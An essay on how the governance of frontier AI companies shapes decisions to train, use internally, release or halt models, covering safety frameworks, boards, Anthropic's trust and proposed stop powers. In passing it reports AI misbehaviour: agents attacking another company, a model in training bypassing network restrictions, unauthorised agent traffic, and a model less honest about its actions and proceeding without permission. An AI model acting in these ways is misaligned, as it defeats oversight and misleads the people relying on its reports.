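# How the design of AI companies and regulators shapes decisions about advanced AI

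## Which decisions are made, who makes them and how they go wrong

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. They train a model on very large amounts of data and then refine it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The companies expect some of these models to be dangerous, because a malicious user could exploit them or because a model might act against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

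A go/no-go decision is a decision to start, continue or stop the training, internal use or release of an advanced AI model. Few people make these decisions. What they know, and the consequences they would face for a mistake, depend partly on who owns the company, who reviews the evidence, who may refuse and what the law requires.

### Documents and company forms

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that such frameworks share. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds. High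 applies to a model that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical applies to one that opens an unprecedented route.

A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is more demanding because it must give a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and reviewers must accept it before work continues. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI treats them as an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) and concedes that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard. A system card is a public document, released with a model at launch, that describes the model's tests and safeguards.

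A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, with a trust above it whose members have no financial interest in the company (Caputo 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*).

### Four decisions

The earliest decision is whether to start or continue a training run. Researchers design the run. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they may continue past the High threshold with suitable security controls, but at Critical the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. By August 2026, OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. That month, OpenAI suspended RL training for two weeks on models meant for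 deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI's September guidelines would give more people a say in such runs. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, the training team prepares a safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published the guidelines. In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside evaluators, and METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with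 four firms*.

The next decision is whether to use the model inside the company. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Internal use is a significant step because employees can give the model access to the internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Executives and safety staff make this decision with little outside scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a drug company must send trial protocols to the American regulator before testing begins, whereas internal use of an AI model produces no comparable signal.

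Researchers know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Regulators are gaining a partial view of internal use through the private periodic reports that companies must submit under new rules in California, New York and the European Union (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). But it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use at all, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

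The decision to release a model has the most explicit procedure. At OpenAI, safety staff measure the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews their reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and accepts any remaining risk. The advisory group cannot block a decision, because leadership may decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it. These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting them, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

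OpenAI recently decided to release one model and withhold its successor. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity and set out the stronger safeguards under which it would release it. Later that month it cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking the user's permission.

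Staff have far less time to decide during an incident. Since August 2026, OpenAI's automated monitors have been supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they must pause the run or evaluation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Junior staff may therefore have to stop work that executives approved. The leadership decides on longer halts. After a model in training bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

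Regulators usually get involved after an incident. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, staff investigate an incident and determine whether the law requires them to report it. Prosecutors can act even later. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

These four decisions depend on many smaller ones. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, with earlier ones including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time a chief executive sees a recommendation, much more junior staff may have settled most of it.

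### Good decisions and good outcomes

Quality of judgement means how well a decision used the evidence available at the time, not how it turned out. Because serious accidents are rare, most reckless decisions still end well.

A short record of releases without serious harm is weak evidence that a company is careful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm at a reckless company and a 0.2% chance at a careful one, and that releases are independent. The reckless company then has a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without serious harm, compared with 98% for the careful one. Such a record is only about 1.6 times as likely from the careful company, and it would have to cover about sixty releases to be twenty times as likely. No frontier company has a record that long with models of the present kind, and each new model differs from the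 last.

People tend to judge decisions by their results. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes. The students knew that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, yet they rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the outcome was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but a pre-registered replication with 692, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the effect again. Students and online workers reading short vignettes differ greatly from a company's board, but a board that has watched several releases go well could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the decisions behind them were sound.

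Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging a decision by whether the deciders disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. A reviewer can then use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, or to fault a bad decision that did no harm. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees warned executives about weak monitoring of model tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to move fast to keep releases on time. The account is based on messages the reporters saw and on staff who spoke anonymously, so it may not include the executives' full reasoning. But if the account is accurate, the reply was poor when the executives sent it, regardless of what the models did later.

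An outsider also cannot judge a company's decision just by comparing it with another company's. In August 2026, within days of each other, OpenAI paused training and Anthropic argued, based on a 186-page risk report, that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had different models and safeguards, so both may have judged well, or neither. To tell, an outsider would need the evidence and reasoning behind each decision.

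### A rule of thumb

A simple expected-value rule helps to locate what goes wrong. Let p be the assessed probability of serious harm, L the loss the decider would bear if it happened, and B the decider's gain from going ahead. A decider who weighs only these will go ahead if

p × L < B

or, put differently, if p is below B/L. That ratio is the highest risk the decider will tolerate.

A hypothetical company would gain $1bn from a release. If the release went wrong, it would cost society $500bn, which falls within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The company itself could bear at most $20bn of that through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

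| Whose loss counts | B | L | Highest tolerable p | Expected loss at p = 1% | Decision at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | $1bn | $500bn | 0.2% | $5bn | Stop |
| The company's | $1bn | $20bn | 5% | $0.2bn | Go ahead |

The company in the example tolerates a risk of up to 5%, which is 25 times the 0.2% that society would tolerate. When the risk p is between those two limits, the company makes the wrong choice for everyone else, even though nobody has lied, miscalculated or ignored a warning.

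The rule leaves a lot out. Users benefit from a model as well as the developer, and if they gained $9bn, the risk society could tolerate would rise to 2%, still well below the company's 5%. Deaths are hard to convert into dollars, and a cautious decider would want a margin on top of the expected loss. Most "no" decisions really mean "not yet", so B is often only the value of not waiting, which may be small for a two-week pause. The hardest problem is estimating p, because there is no long record of past disasters to calculate it from. OpenAI's frameworks call for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, or for risk within "acceptable levels", and leave the judgement to people.

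### Where institutions change the answer

Institutions can affect this calculation by changing the information used to estimate p, how much of L falls on the decider, the size of B, or who applies the rule.

The information behind p comes from tests, staff who notice something odd and outsiders with access, and each source can fail. A test may not draw out everything a model can do, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on capability. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, which amounts to raising p when the evidence is thin. Organisational failures are harder to correct this way. Caputo observed that OpenAI's chief executive controlled who sat on the advisory group, while the board depended on that group for the information it needed to check him. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, leadership still appoints the members. One remedy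 is an internal audit unit, which tests a company's controls and reports to the board instead of to management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) connects internal audit to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about risk management.

The share of L that falls on the decider depends mainly on law. Fines, damages and compulsory insurance bring the company's loss closer to society's. In the example, raising the company's maximum loss from $20bn to $100bn would cut the risk it would tolerate from 5% to 1%, with no change in its motives or technology. How risk is defined also matters. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold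 than in the company's own Preparedness Framework.

Competition and finance determine B. OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading for stock market listings, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and a company that releases a model late can lose customers and investors. A lead lowers B. Mowshowitz argued in September that Anthropic's strong position allowed it to hold back its next large models. Safeguards lower p, but they also lower B. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and its tighter security has delayed research.

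Whose p, L and B count depends on who has the authority to decide. If the chief executive alone decides, the release depends on his estimate of the risk. If three senior reviewers each have a veto, the work goes ahead only when the most worried of them finds the risk tolerable. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. Additional vetoes add less protection if the reviewers all read the same test results, share the same assumptions and own shares in the same company, because they will tend to make the same mistake. A veto also does little if the reviewer learns of the danger only after the run has finished.

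## Ownership and boards, and who can overrule the chief executive

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or reverse his decisions. If he wants to release a model that others think dangerous, the board is usually the last body inside the company that can stop him. To do so, it must have legal power over the decision, or at least the power to dismiss the person who makes it. Directors must also learn of the danger in time to act, and be independent enough to object, which is hard for people who owe their seats or their wealth to the executives they oversee. Finally, the board must be able to withstand the reaction, because staff can resign, investors can withhold money and business partners can hire the people who leave.

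OpenAI's board had more legal power over its chief executive than most company boards have, but when it dismissed him in November 2023, he was back within five days.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity. When donations fell short, it created a for-profit subsidiary in which people could invest for a capped return. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that the charity's board kept final authority over the business and chose its own successors. Shareholders could neither vote the directors out nor sue them for neglecting profits. Microsoft, the main investor, had no seat on the board.

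The directors' access to information was much weaker. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Much of the case against Altman came from two of his own executives: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified about it in October 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the three directors who did not work at the company. Most of its evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved. He sent the memo as a disappearing message because he feared a leak.

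On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned that day. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. The employees had money at stake, because they held equity and a planned sale of their shares depended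 on the company's valuation of over $80bn. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley resigned, Sutskever lost his board seat, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

Microsoft's offer strongly influenced the outcome. Employees who threaten to resign usually risk losing their pay and projects, but these employees could expect to continue the same work under the same leader, at a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power. The directors could keep Altman out of OpenAI but could not stop its staff from following him. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had a reason to give in, because if the staff left, the charity would control an almost empty company while the research continued at Microsoft, outside the charity's control.

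The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The investigators attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, warning to the main stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The finding about Altman's conduct deserves some caution, because OpenAI never published the full report and the board that commissioned it was appointed under the deal that reinstated him. The finding about the directors' expectations is easier to accept, because Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, testified that he had not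 expected employees to feel strongly either way.

The crisis at OpenAI shows that a board's legal authority is not enough when staff and partners can take the work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could hold back a dangerous model. Dismissing a popular chief executive without explanation is about the most disruptive thing a board can do, and delaying one release by two months would give employees far less reason to leave. OpenAI's directors also gave staff no evidence that might have outweighed their loyalty to the chief executive and their interest in their shares.

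### OpenAI's restructuring and its safety committee

In 2024 OpenAI planned to release its business from the control of its parent charity and turn it into a public benefit corporation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argued at the time that public benefit status would be a "fig leaf", because investors would still choose the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object because they supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

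The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation controls the company through a special right to appoint and remove directors, which does not depend on the size of its stake.

The attorneys general attached conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is a stricter duty than directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation's board and can demand additional safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own framework would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can observe meetings of the company's board but may not sit on it. OpenAI must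 also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The committee therefore has considerable legal power, but its independence is less certain. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Every committee member except Kolter sat on both boards, so the same person could approve a plan as a company director and review its safety as a committee member. The committee also relies heavily on OpenAI's own staff, including the Safety Advisory Group, for information.

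Little is publicly known about what the committee has done. In 2024 it spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and made recommendations on governance, security and transparency. It also examined the safety tests of the o1 model before its release. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, and he declined to answer, citing confidentiality. The committee may get problems fixed before they reach a vote, or it may never object; the public record doesn't show which. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count its power to halt a release as "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

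The conditions also depend on the officials who negotiated them. An expert on the two companies' structures told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The November lawsuit suggests that California's attorney general, at least, is willing to confront the company for now.

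### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before its crisis, chose a different arrangement. Anthropic has ordinary investors, but some of its directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company. In 2023, Anthropic said it expected the trustees to deal with extreme risks and stay out of everyday commercial decisions.

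Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees elect new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined in 2026. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may be good at spotting conflicts of interest but may need help judging whether a model is dangerous.

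Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of directors within four years. In April 2026 it announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had created that majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, accepted the claim only with reservations, and the share structure that Anthropic disclosed later that year gives grounds for his reservations.

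Anthropic has seven directors. The trust elects four of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust nominates the fourth but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders hold a majority of shareholder votes.

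The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It has to act through the directors, and a dismissal would normally take four of their seven votes. If the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the founders stood by him, the trustees could fill three seats with people who agreed with them. For the fourth vote, they would have to persuade either the director in the shared seat or one of the three directors elected by the founders' votes. If the shared seat were empty, the founders could refuse nominees they expected to side with the trust. The trust therefore has a nominal majority, but in a direct conflict with the founders it can be sure of only three votes.

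The stock market listing of November 2026 made the founders' position more secure. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many shares the company sells to the public. A majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four founders can outvote all public investors combined on those matters. This protects the company from shareholders who want faster releases, but the trust now faces one organised bloc where it might otherwise have faced scattered investors.

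The trust's power over the board had the perverse effect of making Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

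In the 2023 design, most changes to the trust needed the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make them without it. The trust's legal designers wanted to be able to correct mistakes in an untried arrangement. They explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic did not publish the percentages, and AI Lab Watch, a website that scrutinises AI companies, objected that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

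A supermajority of investors could still end Anthropic's trust in 2026, according to a paper that Fortune reported on that June, though the paper judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. On Mowshowitz's reading of the listing documents, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold a special class of shares that carry votes on certain matters, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff may therefore be able to help defeat the trust by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did when they defeated their board.

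If enough founders left, their special share would eventually lapse, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so no single annual election could replace all the directors. But these provisions may take effect only after the most important decisions about advanced AI have been made.

The trust also has the less drastic power, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to request an external review of the company's risk reports. It reportedly did not do so for the report of August 2026, on which Anthropic based its case against a pause. The trustees may have found the report convincing, and a review takes time. But a review would have given them a source of information other than management, and it would have been far less disruptive than a fight over board seats. Requesting a review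 of every report would also keep the request from looking like an accusation, as it would if the trust made one only in a crisis.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have no comparable body. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a conventional company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought it in 2014, and that Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's leaders can advise against a release, but Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board make the final decision. This position also provides some safety, because Alphabet earns most of its money elsewhere and can afford to delay a model.

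At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. The Straits Times links this kind of control to Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn over children's safety. Other shareholders knew about the issue and had raised it at annual meetings for years, but the company resisted and they had no way to force a decision.

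Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status within about a year and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX's listing in 2026 concentrated power in Musk. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic's founder share in the same tradition. But Amodei needs at least three other founders to agree with him, and the trust can always put three directors on Anthropic's board.

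| Company | Who chooses most of the directors | What stands in the way of overruling the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The two boards share most of their members; staff and partners may side with him |
| Anthropic | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent for one seat | The trust is sure of only three votes in seven |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page and Brin, through their votes | The founders would have to accept the decision |
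| Meta | Zuckerberg | He can replace the directors |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | He can replace the directors |

Founder control has one advantage for safety. A founder who cannot be dismissed can stop a profitable project without fearing his investors. A cautious founder can use that freedom well, but the decision then depends on his judgement, and nobody can overrule him if he is wrong.

### Do unusual structures make a difference?

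Sceptics say that investors and staff decide what a company does, regardless of its charter. Their best evidence is from November 2023, when Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board but could offer money, computers and jobs. Votes are also a poor guide to influence at Anthropic. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100bn, but the shares they receive carry no general voting rights. They also supply much of Anthropic's computing power, under contracts that it must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity, so a long pause would be expensive even if no investor objected. Employees own shares too, and since the listing they can see every day how a delay affects the share price.

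Competition adds to the difficulty. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that a cautious company achieves little if its rivals carry on, and that a company bound to a mission may lose investors and engineers to those rivals. To keep up, it may have to become more like them. They wrote this in 2024, when OpenAI seemed about to end the charity's control altogether.

Later events support the other side. OpenAI did not get everything it wanted, because its origin as a charity gave two attorneys general the authority to bargain with it. They obtained a committee with power to halt a release and a duty to put the mission first on safety questions. No official had similar leverage over Meta or xAI. OpenAI's structure had failed to protect a board's decision in 2023, but it protected the charity's control in 2025, when public officials with legal powers had months to put pressure on the company.

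Some older companies have prospered without answering mainly to investors. In Denmark and other parts of Europe, charitable foundations own and run large businesses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these businesses generally perform about as well as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. The evidence on their social effects is thinner but also fairly positive. However, few of these firms have had to raise tens of billions of dollars in a race against rivals, and foundations may suit businesses that were already stable. Their record also doesn't show that such a company will refuse a large profit to avoid a small chance of disaster.

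Anthropic has not yet had to make that refusal in public. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary over safety and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The public benefit form would let him keep that promise. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by La Nación, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter, where the offer was so high that the directors had a duty to accept it even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused the offer, but they would also have been free to accept it, because the law gives the public no means of holding them to its interests. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic acknowledged when it explained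 why it needed the trust.

On this evidence, unusual structures are worth having, but mainly for narrow decisions prepared in advance. A board that tries to remove the chief executive has to confront the staff, investors and partners all at once. If it delays one model under a rule that everyone has known about for a year, few people have cause to resign. Structures also work better when someone outside the company can enforce them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting the government, employees or AI safety organisations appoint one or a few directors, and offering lighter regulation to companies with stronger boards. They also warn that regulators might then relax because a company's structure looks reassuring, when nobody yet knows whether it works.

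### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues try to design a power to stop AI development that is narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive. They observe that different people have the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and that no structure connects them. Companies build and decide, evaluators can inspect and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to state who inside it can say no, who outside it can check the decision, and what happens when development moves faster than checking. An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a measurable number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has done so.

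The first proposed measure would give every important decision a named owner. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether it can still be undone, and afterwards it would add what happened. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, but objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff can speak freely. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the project going ahead. AI agents, which continue to act on an instruction long after someone gives it, would each need a named owner, a written purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

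The second measure is a supervisor inside the company with authority to stop three actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor's team would have the same access as employees, but its money would come from a fund that all participating companies pay into. Disagreements with management would go to a named senior executive, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, so the chief executive could not dismiss them.

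The approach is modelled on banking, where supervisors can move from asking a question to issuing a warning to giving an order. The paper concedes that such supervision can fail. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The third measure is to publish two times for each new generation of models: how long the company took to build it and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and one team reviews the models in order, taking eight months for each. The team would finish reviewing the third model just as the fifth was ready, so the company would be making decisions about the fifth without any review of the fourth. The paper calls this backlog "review debt". It proposes that each company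 announce in advance which checks it must complete before it takes the next step. It does not claim that checking must always be faster than building, and a review that finishes on time can still be wrong. An incident involving OpenAI's agents shows why the delay matters: engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

A company could start by publishing the names, the times and its own rule, which would not require it to slow down or reveal technical secrets. A contract would later create the power to stop work, taking effect only once enough companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not be bound alone. Eventually that power would need to be backed by law, because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad.

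The case for these measures rests on analogy. The authors collected fifty older mechanisms, from juries to car recalls, and found that nearly all of them started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They do not say how many such rules failed, and they accept that neither the examples nor the theory proves that the measures would work for AI. Three of the authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in companies keeping more records.

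Even so, the proposal addresses two of the weaknesses that led to the defeat of OpenAI's board. A written record would have forced the directors to check their evidence and hear Altman's reply before they acted. A supervisor can halt a training run without removing the chief executive, so employees who disagree with the halt don't have to choose between the chief executive and the board.

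## Written commitments to stop, and the competition that strains them

A safety framework lets a company decide when to halt before it is under pressure to carry on. Once a model is finished and has a launch date, the losses from a delay are obvious, while the test results that suggest danger are still disputed. A company that wrote its rule two years earlier did not know which product the rule would delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which suspend trading at a level fixed in advance so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

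Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. It hoped staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and so build them faster. The plan also relied on rivals and governments from the start. Anthropic hoped that rivals would adopt similar rules, that a model crossing a threshold would give governments a reason to act, and that governments would be helping by the time the most demanding safeguards were due.

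AI companies also have less opportunity than older industries to wait for an accident before writing their rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that dangerous abilities can appear suddenly and that some of the harm could be irreversible. They add that when a company states the most risk it will accept, outsiders can see whether it later accepts more.

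### From threshold to exception

Anthropic, for example, has had to apply its rule on chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Staff then test whether a model has reached the threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results did not establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that a more powerful model is available before they end.

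A model over the threshold needs safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3, which it introduced in May 2025. They include automatic filters on users' requests and the model's answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. When Anthropic cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it applies the safeguards as a precaution.

Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies measure both how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. For example, a company might decide that if a model helps novices complete half the steps in making a weapon, its filters must stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get that help. If the filters stop only 990, the company pauses until they improve. The company should also explain why 999 is enough by estimating how much harm the one attempt that gets through could do.

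At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust. The company can therefore amend the policy when it becomes inconvenient, but must publish the new version.

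Frameworks also contain exceptions, and the most important ones concern competitors. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

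OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. OpenAI may reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions should prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but a less careful rival can still lead it to lower its requirements. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against one another's could all lower their standards together.

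### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Vague phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One of two researchers first scored each heading, and two others reviewed all the scores.

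| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
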